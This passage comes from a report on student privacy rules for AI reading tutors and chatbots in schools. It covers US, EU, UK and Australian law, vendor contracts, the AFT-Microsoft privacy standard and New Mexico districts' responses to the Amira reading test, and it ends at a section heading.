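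**Someone removes the identifying details first.** Once a school or vendor has removed everything that identifies a student and reasonably judged that nobody could identify the student, it can release the data without consent, and FERPA no longer limits its use. The vendor can make that judgment itself unless its contract says otherwise. The Department of Education gives the example of a tutoring company that removes all identifying details, including the school and most geographic information, from data such as time spent and success rates, then uses the data to build new products.

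That example involves keystrokes and scores, but a recording without Rosa's name still contains her voice and anything personal she says. All4Ed suggests that states count data as de-identified only if nobody can reverse the process. A raw voice recording would be unlikely to meet that test. Measurements taken from the recording, with nothing that links them to a child, would be more likely to meet it.

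COPPA makes federal law stricter for Rosa's recording than for a teenager's. If a company recorded her through an online service, the rule would still apply after the company deleted her name, because a file containing her voice is still personal information. COPPA would not cover the same recording of a 15-year-old. It probably would not cover recordings of seven-year-olds that a school made on its own equipment and later gave away, because the rule covers companies that collect data from children online. In those cases FERPA would be the main federal limit, and a district that believed it had made the files anonymous could share them without asking parents.

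Selling recordings can trigger another federal law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment. Schools must tell parents, and let them opt out, before students take part in activities that collect their personal information for marketing or sale. The law makes an exception when the only purpose is to develop or provide educational products, which would cover improving a reading tutor but not building a general voice assistant. When the law does apply, it doesn't require schools to ask parents for permission first.

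## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

In the European Union, a general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers school records as well as shops' customer lists and hospital files. Europe has no close equivalent of FERPA or COPPA. The GDPR applies to any recording that someone could reasonably link to a person. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. Australia divides responsibility between federal and state privacy laws, and some of its states have built their own AI tools for schools.

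Suppose Rosa's family moves to Denmark, and her new school has her read aloud to the same program.

### The legal basis for recording a student

Under the GDPR, a data controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor handles the data only on the controller's instructions. For an AI reading tutor, the controller is normally the school or the municipality that runs the school, and the vendor is a processor. If the vendor uses recordings of students for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor.

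Under the GDPR, every controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. A public school usually relies on the basis for tasks in the public interest, which must be set out in national or EU law. Teaching children to read is such a task, so the school can have a pupil read to the program without asking her parents. This basis is much harder to apply when the data is used to improve a company's product.

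Parental consent is a weak legal basis for a public school to use student data. Consent is valid only if people give it freely, and according to the GDPR's preamble, they are unlikely to do so when a public authority holds most of the power. A parent may agree because she doesn't want her child to be the only one left out of the lesson. She can also withdraw her consent at any time.

In 2019, Sweden's data protection regulator fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, roughly €20,000, after a high school there tested face recognition for taking attendance. The trial covered 22 students for about three weeks. Their families had agreed to it, but the regulator held that the consent was invalid because students depend on their school.

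### Voices and advance risk assessments

The Swedish school also broke the GDPR's rule on biometric data. The law defines these as data that come from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral traits and can identify the person or confirm their identity. It generally bans using them to identify people, with limited exceptions, such as explicit consent or a national law serving a substantial public interest.

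An ordinary recording of Rosa reading is therefore personal data but probably not biometric data. A voiceprint that a program uses to recognize her is both. It is unclear whether a classroom recorder creates biometric data when it computes something like a voiceprint only to tell speakers apart. Her dyslexia risk score may have stronger protection than the recording it came from, because the GDPR's general ban on processing biometric data to identify people also covers health data.

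If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the school must also complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to students and how the school will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the school must consult the regulator. European regulators look for warning signs such as scoring people, handling data about children and using new technology. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment, and a reading tutor shows all three of these. FERPA has no such requirement, so an American district can meet its federal duties without a written risk assessment.

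### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules about what an AI system may do, on top of the GDPR's rules about data. Since February 2, 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice, but not from the content of what someone writes.

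The EU AI Act bans an AI tutor from inferring from a student's voice that she is frustrated, for example to switch her to an easier story. The tutor may still make that switch because she misread six words. The ban doesn't cover a chatbot that infers from a typed message that a student is upset, although the GDPR still applies to the message.

The act also classes several educational uses as high-risk, meaning that vendors may sell such systems but must meet extra requirements. These uses are:

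- deciding on admission or assigning students to schools
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating in tests

A tutor that scores Rosa's reading and picks her next exercise fits the second description well. A vendor can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Keeping an updated estimate of one child's skills looks like profiling.

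Makers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and use training data that represent the people the system will serve. The last requirement gives speech recognition vendors a reason to collect more recordings of children with accents or speech disorders, but they will still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

These requirements are not yet in force. They were due on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for education as December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then can get a further grace period. A school that buys a reading tutor this winter can therefore rely on little EU law beyond the ban on emotion recognition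 and the GDPR.

### Denmark and Google

The longest-running European case about school software began in Helsingør, a town north of Copenhagen. A friend borrowed an eight-year-old boy's school computer and posted a message on YouTube, which exposed the boy's name and school, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids' data on school laptops* (2024). The boy's father complained to the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, in 2019.

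The complaint led to an examination of Google's Chromebook laptops and Workspace, its package of email and document tools. In July 2022 Datatilsynet banned the municipality from using Workspace. Among other failings, the municipality had not properly assessed the risks in advance, according to *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022), a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data regulators. That fall, Datatilsynet ordered 53 municipalities to change their agreements with Google.

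In January 2024 Datatilsynet (2024) ruled that the municipalities had a legal basis for only some of the purposes for which they passed students' data to Google. It accepted providing the service, keeping it secure, supporting communication and meeting legal obligations. It did not accept improving Google's products (Digital Watch, *Danish DPA restricts schools from sending student data to Google*). The municipalities had until August to comply, and Danish law allows a fine or up to six months in prison for ignoring such an order.

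According to DKNYT's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning*, Google promised the municipalities' association in June 2024, before the deadline, that it would stop collecting and using the students' data. Datatilsynet accepted the solution, and the children kept their laptops.

In January 2026 the regulator also formally criticized 51 of the municipalities for not making the necessary assessments before they acquired the product. *Nytt om personvern* (2026), in the Nordic law journal Lov&Data, reports the regulator's conclusion that a public body cannot lawfully buy and start using a product if it cannot establish what the product does with personal data.

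This matters for Rosa's recordings because Amira Learning's European policy requires the education authority's written permission to train on identifiable data. By the Danish reasoning, that permission is not enough, since the authority can only permit uses of students' data that national law allows. In the Google case, the law did not allow the data to be used to improve the supplier's products. A vendor could argue, as under COPPA, that a better tutor serves education, but Google's improvements would also have reached schools.

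### Austria and Microsoft

The Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde, reached a similar result in a case that began in 2023, when the father of a high-school student asked what data her school's Microsoft 365 Education account had produced about her. He got an incomplete answer, and in June 2024 the privacy group noyb filed complaints on her behalf.

The Datenschutzbehörde's written ruling, *Bescheid* (2025), shows how little the people responsible knew. The education ministry had negotiated the terms with Microsoft, and the school had chosen the product from the ministry's list in 2018. At a hearing, the ministry could not explain what certain cookies (small files that websites leave on a user's device) were for, or what Microsoft meant by using data for "business modeling". The regulator had the impression that Microsoft had not disclosed everything during the negotiations. Logs from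 the student's account also contained the names of LinkedIn, OpenAI and the advertising company Xandr, and nobody had told her why.

The regulator rejected Microsoft's argument that it was only a processor. It found that Microsoft was a controller for the data it used for its own reporting, business modeling and product improvements, and held the school and the ministry jointly responsible for the rest. Microsoft had four weeks to give the student a full answer that a minor could understand, including whether it had sent her data to the three outside services. The school and ministry had ten weeks.

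Two other findings also apply to other vendors. The regulator found nothing unlawful in Microsoft's software when the software processed data only for school purposes. It also repeated its view that removing the link to a person is itself a use of personal data. A vendor would therefore need a legal basis to make an anonymous copy of Rosa's recording for training, whereas under FERPA the main question is whether the finished copy still identifies her.

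In a second decision in January 2026, the regulator found that Microsoft had placed tracking cookies on the student's device without consent and ordered it to stop within four weeks, according to noyb (2026). According to Microsoft's documentation, these cookies serve advertising, among other purposes. The company said its product meets all data protection standards and schools can keep using it. It had not yet decided whether to change the cookies or go to court, according to heise online's *Not allowed*. The rulings bind only the parties to one student's complaint, so other schools did not have to stop using the software.

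### The United Kingdom

England's education department has written standards specifically for generative AI. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated in January 2026, is guidance for companies that sell to schools, and carries no penalties of its own. Under the standards, vendors should:

- give students a privacy notice in language suited to their age, and show it again at regular intervals
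- say where they process the data
- carry out an impact assessment during development and keep it current
- avoid using personal data for commercial purposes, including training or fine-tuning models, unless they have confirmed a lawful basis

The section on copyright is stricter than the one on privacy. A student usually owns the copyright in her own work, so a vendor should not use it to train models or develop products without permission, which must come from a parent if the student is under 18. This clearly covers an essay, but it would protect Rosa less because she is reading aloud a story that somebody else wrote.

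Some of the other standards mean collecting more data. Products should log what students type and what the AI replies, and alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs that a child is at risk. They should also report to teachers how long each student uses the tool, how often students ask it to do their thinking for them and how emotionally engaged each student is, without revealing what the student wrote. A school may well want to know if a child has told a chatbot about abuse, but the logs that make this possible are also among the most sensitive records a vendor could lose.

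The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, says in *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)* that a vendor acting for a school must use children's information solely for the school's educational purposes. Using it to develop products is a separate purpose and may make the vendor a controller.

The ICO audited 28 companies in 2024 and 2025 for *Edtech examined* (2026). Most believed they were only processors, but almost 70% were controllers for at least some uses, according to Leiu's *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, a law firm's summary. Around 70% also had contracts with schools that lacked required details, and a similar share either did not set clear retention periods or kept data too long without good reason. More than 40% had never done an impact assessment. The companies did better on information security.

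Several of the companies trained AI features on children's data. One had sold anonymized student profiles to education researchers, and another held "anonymized" data that it could link to individuals. The ICO also found cases in which a vendor's own suppliers could keep children's data to train AI. A school that read only its contract with the vendor would miss this risk.

Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* reports that the audits were voluntary and covered 28 companies, about 2% of the 1,200 that may be active in England. The audits covered many kinds of school software, so the percentages are a poor guide to AI tutors. The companies accepted 98% of the 596 recommendations, and the ICO has been checking on the 12 companies with the highest risks.

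The ICO did not name the companies. Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me told Schools Week that schools will therefore not know which products were breaking the law (*Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*). The findings will inform a statutory code on children's data in school software.

### Australia

Australia's education ministers approved the Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools in 2023, and schools began using it in 2024. It has six principles, one of which covers privacy, security and safety. Under the framework, schools should avoid collecting student data unnecessarily, limit how long anyone keeps it, prevent its sale, and tell students and parents what a tool collects. The framework has no penalties and does not certify products. Approval by an education department is not a strong guarantee of privacy either, as the University of New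 South Wales study of school apps showed.

In Australia, the binding rules come from privacy laws. The federal Privacy Act covers larger companies and most private schools, while public schools generally fall under state rules. The federal act lets a company use data for a new purpose if people consent, or if the new purpose is related to the original one and people would reasonably expect the use. It is debatable whether a parent would expect a company to train its reading tutor on her child's voice.

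The New South Wales education department has tried to avoid the problem by building its own chatbot, NSWEduChat. It began testing the chatbot in 16 public schools in 2024 and opened it to public school students from Year 5 upward in October 2025. The department runs it in its own cloud environment, so students' conversations don't end up in personal accounts with an AI company. South Australia has a similar tool, EdChat, which it developed with Microsoft.

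A state chatbot removes the vendor's incentive to reuse students' conversations for its own products. But the state still relies on commercial AI models and cloud services, and it holds a very large collection of students' conversations that would attract hackers. NSWEduChat is also not available to children below Year 5, so a school that wants a reading tutor for them still needs a vendor.

### Who decides, who may train and who can enforce

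The table compares the main rules for a public school using a vendor's tool.

| | Who decides to use the tool | Whether the vendor may train on identifiable data | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | School or district, usually without parents' consent | Often, if the school agrees and the use counts as educational; some states forbid it | Education Department and FTC; state attorneys general under COPPA; parents cannot sue under FERPA or COPPA |
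| European Union | School or public authority, within limits set by national law | Only with a legal basis of its own; Denmark found none for improving Google's products | National regulators and courts; individuals can complain and claim compensation |
| United Kingdom | School, after assessing the risks | Only with a lawful basis; the vendor becomes a controller | ICO and courts; individuals can complain and claim compensation |
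| Australia | School or state education department | Depends on consent or reasonable expectation, and on state rules | Federal and state privacy regulators; since 2025, individuals can sue over serious invasions of privacy |

Individual rights made a practical difference in Denmark and Austria, where one father in each country started the case, but the process was slow. The Danish father waited more than four years for the ruling on Google's use of the data, and the Austrian father about two years for the decision on his request. British parents have similar rights, but they cannot learn from the ICO's audits whether their child's app was among those at fault.

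## How schools vet tools and write privacy contracts

A US district can usually share a student's recordings with a vendor without asking the parents, so families depend on how carefully the district checks the vendor first. In a thorough process, a teacher requests a tool, and technology staff read the vendor's privacy policy and assess the risks. The district then signs a data privacy agreement, chooses the settings and tells families. It reviews the tool at each renewal and makes the vendor delete the data when the district stops using the tool.

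There is little research on how districts buy AI tools. *District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground*, which draws on interviews with district leaders, describes them making decisions while policy is uneven and changing quickly. Most other evidence comes from districts' publications, vendors' terms and regulators' findings after something has gone wrong.

### From the request to the risk assessment

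When a teacher asks for a tool, the district first checks whether it has already approved one that does the job. The list of approved tools may be short. Teachers in Falls Church, Virginia, can use four AI tools, according to *Falls Church Schools Detail Classroom AI Use* (Gatz, 2026).

This step fails when teachers can skip it. In July 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its AI model for US school staff. Teachers can sign up on their own with a school email address and a document such as a staff ID or pay stub, Education Week reports. A critic on the National Education Policy Center's website objected that Anthropic was encouraging teachers to upload class rosters, diagnostic data and attendance. Anthropic said that it protects student information as FERPA requires. In August it clarified that teachers who upload student work may still need their district's approval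 (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). Teachers who joined in July could already have uploaded their students' essays by then.

Virginia recently carried out its first survey of AI use in public schools, and 94 of its 131 school divisions (districts) responded. Scott (2026) reports in *Va. finds nearly all school divisions surveyed allow teachers to use AI* that nearly all of them let teachers use AI, but more than half have no tools to monitor that use.

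Staff can learn from a privacy policy what a vendor promises to collect, share and delete, but not whether it keeps those promises. Most of the school apps in the Australian study did not keep theirs. Policies also change, so a district's approval can be based on terms that no longer apply. Amira Learning's US policy of July 20, 2026 lasted about two weeks.

In a risk assessment, staff consider how sensitive the data are, what could go wrong and whether the tool could work with less data. FERPA does not require these assessments, and American districts that do them largely repeat one another's work. The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026) proposes that states examine products for safety, privacy and effectiveness and recommend the good ones to districts. It cites a December 2025 report by Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, which found that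 national efforts to evaluate AI tools are lacking. A state list of recommended products would help small districts most, but one bad decision by the state would affect many schools.

### The agreement and the settings

A data privacy agreement turns the vendor's promises into terms the district can enforce. In the agreement Anthropic offers schools, the district is the controller, and Anthropic is its processor and acts as a school official under FERPA. These labels aren't enough by themselves, since regulators in Austria and Britain found that vendors calling themselves processors had used data for their own purposes. The district also needs terms on model training, de-identified copies, the vendor's own suppliers, breach notices and deletion deadlines.

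Many districts use a standard agreement from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of states and school districts, instead of writing their own. If a vendor has signed it with one district and offered the same terms to others in the state, those districts can join without negotiating.

When the district instead signs the vendor's own draft, it may accept terms it would otherwise have refused, such as the permission to train on student data in Amira Learning's model contract.

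A district may sign a contract long after its teachers have started putting student data into a tool. When a district adopts Claude for Teachers, it takes over the accounts that teachers have already opened with district email addresses, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*. This puts every account under one set of terms, but the district had no say in what teachers uploaded before then.

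A good contract does not help much if nobody changes the settings. Someone has to choose how long the vendor keeps recordings, which grades can use the tool and whether it remembers students between sessions. Canadian schools were exposed in the PowerSchool breach because remote access had been left on. Staff also need to check the settings again after updates, since vendors sometimes add AI to a product that the district approved without it.

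### Notice, renewal and deletion

Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Kelly Clancy, a parent in Brooklyn, learned from her fourth-grade son that his class was replacing physical books with AI reading assessments. A notice before the first lesson would have told her which company was involved and whom to ask. US districts can skip such a notice because FERPA does not require them to name vendors to parents.

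Renewal is the district's best chance to get better terms, because the vendor wants another year's payment. Staff can also compare the current privacy policy and list of suppliers with the ones they approved. A free tool may not have a renewal date. Teachers who sign up for Claude for Teachers by June 30, 2027 get a year free, so an individual account could last into 2028 without the district reviewing it.

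When a contract ends, the district should export the records it needs, tell the vendor to delete the rest and get written confirmation. Schools can easily forget this once a class has moved on to another product. Anthropic promises to delete a departing district's data within 30 days, except data the law requires it to keep, while Amira Learning allows itself 60 days.

### Districts with no AI policy

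A teacher can follow these steps only if the district has written them down. *AI Policy in Virginia Public Schools* (Senechal, Simmons and colleagues, 2026), a report by a research consortium at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), compared only ten districts, so its results are not statewide rates. According to VCU News' *How are AI use and policy changing in schools?*, six of the districts had no policy that explicitly mentioned AI, and the other four had only some language on it. Only two had rules about teachers' use of AI, and most had not changed their data privacy systems to protect student records from it.

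A larger study got a similar result. In *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) at George Mason University searched for public documents from Virginia's 15 largest school divisions and 35 others chosen at random. They found a formal AI policy in 19 of the 50 divisions and none in 29 (58%). The other two were writing one.

Only 2 of the 23 rural divisions in the sample had published a policy, compared with 17 of the other 27 (63%). The researchers think the sample understates the statewide gap because it includes all the largest divisions. However, some divisions keep their guidance behind staff logins, where the researchers could not see it. More than half of the 50 divisions had also published AI guidelines, which recommend good practice but lack the force of a board-approved policy.

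Even a formal policy may not help a teacher decide what to type into a chatbot. Gloucester County clearly bars AI systems from processing information that identifies a student. Other documents refer only to privacy laws, and many divisions do not name any approved tools. As far as Lee and colleagues could tell, 8 of the 19 divisions with a policy also trained teachers in AI. In the state's survey, 15% of responding divisions required teachers to be trained before using AI.

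The problem extends beyond Virginia. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy and Technology finding that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school.

States have started to require AI policies. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 will eventually make every school board adopt one, and a 2025 Arkansas law already covers school districts, according to Education Commission of the States' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2026). Jesse Senechal, a lead author of the VCU report, expects differences between Virginia's school divisions to narrow once the state publishes its guidance, but does not expect the law to change classroom use immediately.

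### The union and Microsoft standard

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, has negotiated protections that districts can add to their own contracts with Microsoft. In September 2026, the union's training center, the National Academy for AI Instruction, signed a two-year agreement with Microsoft, the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which has ten principles.

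Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the academy with the union in a five-year, $23 million partnership, so the academy is not entirely independent of the companies it has to police.

#### Model training

The training ban goes further than FERPA because it also applies to de-identified data. A company may not use student or teacher data to train or improve any AI model, even after removing every identifying detail, or use the data to create synthetic data. The ban covers data the company collected before signing and continues after the agreement ends.

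The one exception is for safety and security. A company may process the data to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming, bullying or a cyberattack. It may also use them to improve a specific safety tool, such as one that flags messages about suicide, but not a general model. It must use as little data as it can and keep records of what it did. If the academy asks, a senior officer of the company must confirm in writing each year that nothing from the safety systems was used elsewhere. The academy may inspect the records, but an outsider would find it hard to tell what data a model had been trained on.

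A second gap concerns telemetry, which is technical data about how the product runs and how people use it, without anything that could reasonably identify a person. A company may use telemetry to improve its products but not to train generative models, which produce text, images or speech. Read literally, this allows the company to train other kinds of model on telemetry. The gap is probably small because telemetry should not contain essays or recordings, though Sparks notes that de-identification does not guarantee anonymity.

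#### Voices and biometric data

Under the standard, companies may not collect biometric data, including voiceprints, face recognition, gaze tracking and guesses about emotions, without a district's explicit written approval. An ordinary recording counts as student data rather than biometric data, and a company may collect it if the product cannot work without it. A company could therefore record Rosa for such a product, but it could not make a voiceprint of her unless the district approved.

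Microsoft got an exemption for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, two products that help students with public speaking. None of the prohibitions in this part of the agreement apply to them, including those on long-term profiling and tracking students' behavior. Microsoft justifies this by saying that the products process only the data they need for coaching, feedback or progress reports, and only when a student starts a speaking activity. The training ban still applies to both.

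The exemption suggests Microsoft thought that analyzing how a student speaks might break the rules. The maker of a reading tutor might ask for the same exemption, since its product does something similar with younger children.

#### Deletion, breaches and remedies

Once a district starts a deletion, the company has 180 days to erase the data from its active systems. It must also delete backups in cycles of no more than 180 days, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the two periods overlap. If they don't, a backup could last almost a year. Even 180 days is much longer than Anthropic's 30 days or the ten business days that Amira Learning promises. The standard does not replace stronger protections, so a district can and should keep a shorter deadline if its existing contract has one.

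A company must notify the district within 72 hours of learning about a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach, even if it does not yet know the details. PowerSchool took ten days to notify districts after learning of its breach.

After a district adds the protections to its contract, it can enforce them itself by seeking damages and by ending the contract if the company does not fix a serious breach. But the standard refers to the remedies available under the district's own agreement, so a limit on Microsoft's liability in that agreement might still apply. Families have to rely on the district to enforce the protections. The standard also requires plain-language guides for parents, which Microsoft published on December 2, but neither parents nor districts can enforce the promise to provide them.

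The academy can remove a company from the standard and announce the removal. It cannot do this merely because a repair is unfinished if the company is working diligently on it.

The promises in the agreement may be hard to check. One question on the form is which operational data Microsoft may process when it supplies the academy, such as a student's class or device. Microsoft answered that this depends on which services the customer uses and how it sets them up, and linked to its general documentation. Microsoft also describes itself as a processor, a position that the Austrian regulator rejected for some of the company's uses of school data. A small district may struggle to get a list of the data if the union's own academy did not get one.

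### Who has signed, and what districts must do

*Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the launch that the protections would take effect on November 1 for every district the company works with, including those that took no action. However, the signed text binds Microsoft only to districts that have opted in. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, also describes the protections as something districts can add to new or existing agreements from November 1. A district that has done nothing should assume that it does not have them. It can ask for them without renegotiating or renewing its agreement.

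Few districts have asked so far. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that about two dozen had expressed interest. That is fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 13,000 districts in the United States, and those that expressed interest may not sign. The article appeared only a month after the terms became available, and more districts may follow when their contracts come up for renewal.

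Modan reports that Anthropic joined on November 10, 2026, and that its agreement took effect that day. Districts have to do less under its terms than under Microsoft's. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026) reports that the standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. AFT (2026) says this makes the protections enforceable in thousands of schools. However, the copy Anthropic signed has the same wording as Microsoft's about districts that have opted in, so a district would be wise to get written confirmation that it is covered.

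The standard probably does not cover teachers who signed up for Claude on their own, because it applies to products that a school, district or other educational body uses under an agreement with the company. Anthropic's separate terms for individual teachers also rule out training on their chats and files, but the district is not a party to those terms.

OpenAI helped found the academy but had not signed by early December. In September the union was still negotiating with OpenAI, and Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said the company was willing to make this kind of agreement.

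Google, the leading supplier of education technology to US schools, has not signed either. It is also in a dispute with districts, including Los Angeles, about AI features in its school software. Google said that districts that opted out of these features would lose access to its search engine, and 39 Democrats in Washington have asked federal regulators to investigate. Signing would not resolve that dispute, because the standard's definition of an educational product leaves out search.

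### Whether the standard reaches reading tutors

The standard covers only generative AI products that companies design and market mainly for education. It excludes general products for office work, communication and search, even when a school pays for them. That leaves out much of what students use, since teenagers use general-purpose chatbots for schoolwork far more often than they use AI tutors such as Khanmigo.

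Speech-scoring tools may fall outside the definition of generative AI because they don't generate content. New Mexico officials say that Amira's reading test is not generative, which fits its scoring, since that only checks speech against a known text. Amira's tutoring is less clear. Claude helps to write the tutor's replies in advance, so they could arguably count as output from generative AI, although the definition fits a chatbot much better.

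If the officials are right, the standard would not cover the reading test even if Amira Learning signed it, and the company has not signed. Anthropic has signed, but that does not bring the test under the standard, because a district that buys Amira has its agreement with Amira Learning.

The standard has its largest gap where schools record the youngest children, because its strict ban on training is worded to cover generative AI. A program that writes a lesson plan for a teacher may fall under the ban, while one that stores a six-year-old's voice is covered by whatever terms the district has negotiated. A reading test can expose a child's recording whether or not it uses generative AI.

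Districts can close the gap themselves by copying the standard's terms into their contracts and replacing "generative AI" with "AI". Vendors of reading tutors would have a serious reason to refuse the training ban, since it would cover even the anonymized recordings that help their programs recognize the speech of children with different accents. A district could compromise by allowing training on recordings only with parents' permission and only for the product it has bought.

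### Critics and signatories

Critics object that the standard is voluntary and does not deal with harm to learning. A company that has signed can leave with 60 days' notice, although the terms should still apply in district contracts that already include them. Clancy, the Brooklyn parent, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" that does not address parents' worries about students' well-being and learning. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Common Dreams that it avoids the question of whether schools should use student-facing AI at all.

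Microsoft replies that districts can enforce the standard once they adopt it, which the AFT sees as the main difference from an ordinary pledge. Michael Mulgrew, president of the AFT's New York City affiliate, said the standard lets districts end agreements with companies that break the rules and seek damages from them. This is a fair answer on privacy, because a district with the terms in its contract has more power than one that relies on a vendor's website. But it does not help districts that never ask for these terms, and so far nearly all districts have not asked.

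The ten principles do not address the objection about learning, and the unions do not claim that they do. The principles include a ban on companion chatbots and limits on decisions made without human review, but a tool could meet all ten and still teach badly. Mulgrew supports New York City's pause on student-facing AI even with the agreement in place. Weingarten has called for schools to keep such tools out of elementary classrooms, and she wants the privacy protections written into law. In Weingarten and Smith (2026), *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too*, published on December 3, she and Microsoft's president warn that the opportunity to protect students while leading in AI is closing.

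## School districts that changed, refused or banned AI tools

New Mexico is the clearest example of school boards responding to worries about student data. In the summer of 2026, some of its districts refused a state-required reading test, while others kept it but changed how long the vendor stored recordings. New York City and Los Angeles restricted AI much more broadly in September, though privacy seems to have mattered less in those decisions.

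### How New Mexico came to require Amira

New Mexico's schools had tested young readers with software from Istation. After Amira Learning bought Istation, the state began using Amira, as Robbins reports in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (2026). Amira tests reading, screens for dyslexia and can also tutor. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, all public and charter schools had to use it in kindergarten through second grade. Idaho is the only other state that requires it for assessments, although six more authorize it.

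New Mexico was under pressure to improve its schools. Casap notes in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that a 2018 court order requires the state to do better by its most underserved students, and that its fourth graders have the lowest reading scores in the country.

The state had few rules for AI in schools. In July 2025, weeks before the requirement began, a working group recommended a statewide list of vetted tools and clear legal limits on vendor contracts, according to the Legislative Education Study Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* (2026). In May 2026, the state's only guidance on classroom AI was still a nonbinding document, News From The States reported. Saraí Ortiz, an analyst for the committee, told lawmakers it was unclear how the education department had vetted Amira or whom it had consulted. Some lawmakers at the meeting were keen on AI. Senator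 Ant Thornton thought it could personalize each student's education and make the teacher more of a coach, according to Government Technology.

### The refusals in Santa Fe and Los Alamos

Parents in Santa Fe and Albuquerque organized against the program. One of them, Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee, made a website to help families opt out. *Meet the Mom Winning Against AI in Schools w/ Ifeoma Ozoma*, an episode of the podcast The Maybe, credits her with getting 15 districts to leave in six weeks. That is generous, because in early August the state itself gave every district the option to leave.

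On July 15, a state official and Amira Learning's chief executive, Mark Angel, defended the program before lawmakers. Two weeks later, Santa Fe's superintendent, Christine Griffin, announced that her district would not use it until the state issued guidance on student privacy. Parents had said they feared the company was saving children's voices to train commercial products. If no guidance came by August 14, a week into the school year, Santa Fe would switch to i-Ready, which it already used for math and which did not record voices. i-Ready might record them in the future, since its publisher has been adding speech recognition for reading exercises.

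Los Alamos' superintendent, Jennifer Guy, wrote to the state education secretary, Mariana Padilla, that families were asking questions her district could not fully answer. They wanted to know where the recordings were stored, how long the company kept them and who could listen to them. Guy paused Amira and switched to DIBELS, a test in which a teacher listens to each child.

Amira Learning has answers to some of these questions. Its *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual* for 2026–27, for example, covers encryption and the company's rule that it sends audio only to Amazon Web Services. But Guy asked for answers that her district could verify, and the manual is only the company's own account. Amira Learning was also changing its answer about how long recordings are kept that summer, as it rewrote its US privacy policy.

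On August 4 the state loosened the requirement, allowing districts to use paper tests or apply for a waiver to give a different assessment, according to Jones, a reporter for the Albuquerque news outlet The Paper. Amira Learning's new privacy policy, which lets districts decide how long to keep recordings, has the same date. New Mexico may well have prompted that change, but the company was also dealing with other states.

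By September 1, 18 of New Mexico's 89 districts and 100 charter schools (just under 10%), including Santa Fe, Farmington and Roswell, had chosen a test other than Amira, Romero reports in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (2026). The share of students could be quite different, because a single charter school counts the same as a city's whole school system.

### Albuquerque and Las Cruces keep the test

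Albuquerque, the state's largest district, kept Amira. Superintendent Gabriella Durán Blakey said in early August that the district was following the state's guidance and that Amira was the dyslexia screener it had to use. Jones reports that the district was also recording third graders and four-year-olds in pre-kindergarten every week through headsets, which went beyond the requirement. Speech recognition makes the most mistakes with very young children, so the recordings of the four-year-olds were probably the least useful for scoring.

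At a school board meeting on August 19, opponents presented a petition with nearly 800 signatures to halt the program immediately. They objected to the collection of biometric data and possible bias against children who were not native English speakers. They also objected that the opt-out form did not mention AI, so parents who read it might not have realized it concerned a program that recorded their children.

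Albuquerque Public Schools then told parents that Amira Learning had deleted all its recordings from the previous school year and earlier, and had supplied a certificate confirming this. The company would now delete recordings of assessments within 48 hours. On August 26, district leaders said they would keep Amira but record less, according to KUNM's *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (2026).

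The 48-hour limit is a smaller concession than it sounds, because it is now Amira Learning's default for assessment audio. Recording less and deleting the old files were larger concessions. But a certificate that covers recordings does not cover a speech model the company has already trained on some of them. The Federal Trade Commission required Edmodo to delete models as well as data, but a school district would have to negotiate for that.

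Las Cruces also obtained written confirmation that the company had deleted its old recordings (Willis, 2026, *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s future*). The argument continued, and board members discussed whether the test was reliable, how schools were using it in class and whether the district would keep it.

### Lawmakers ask for parental consent

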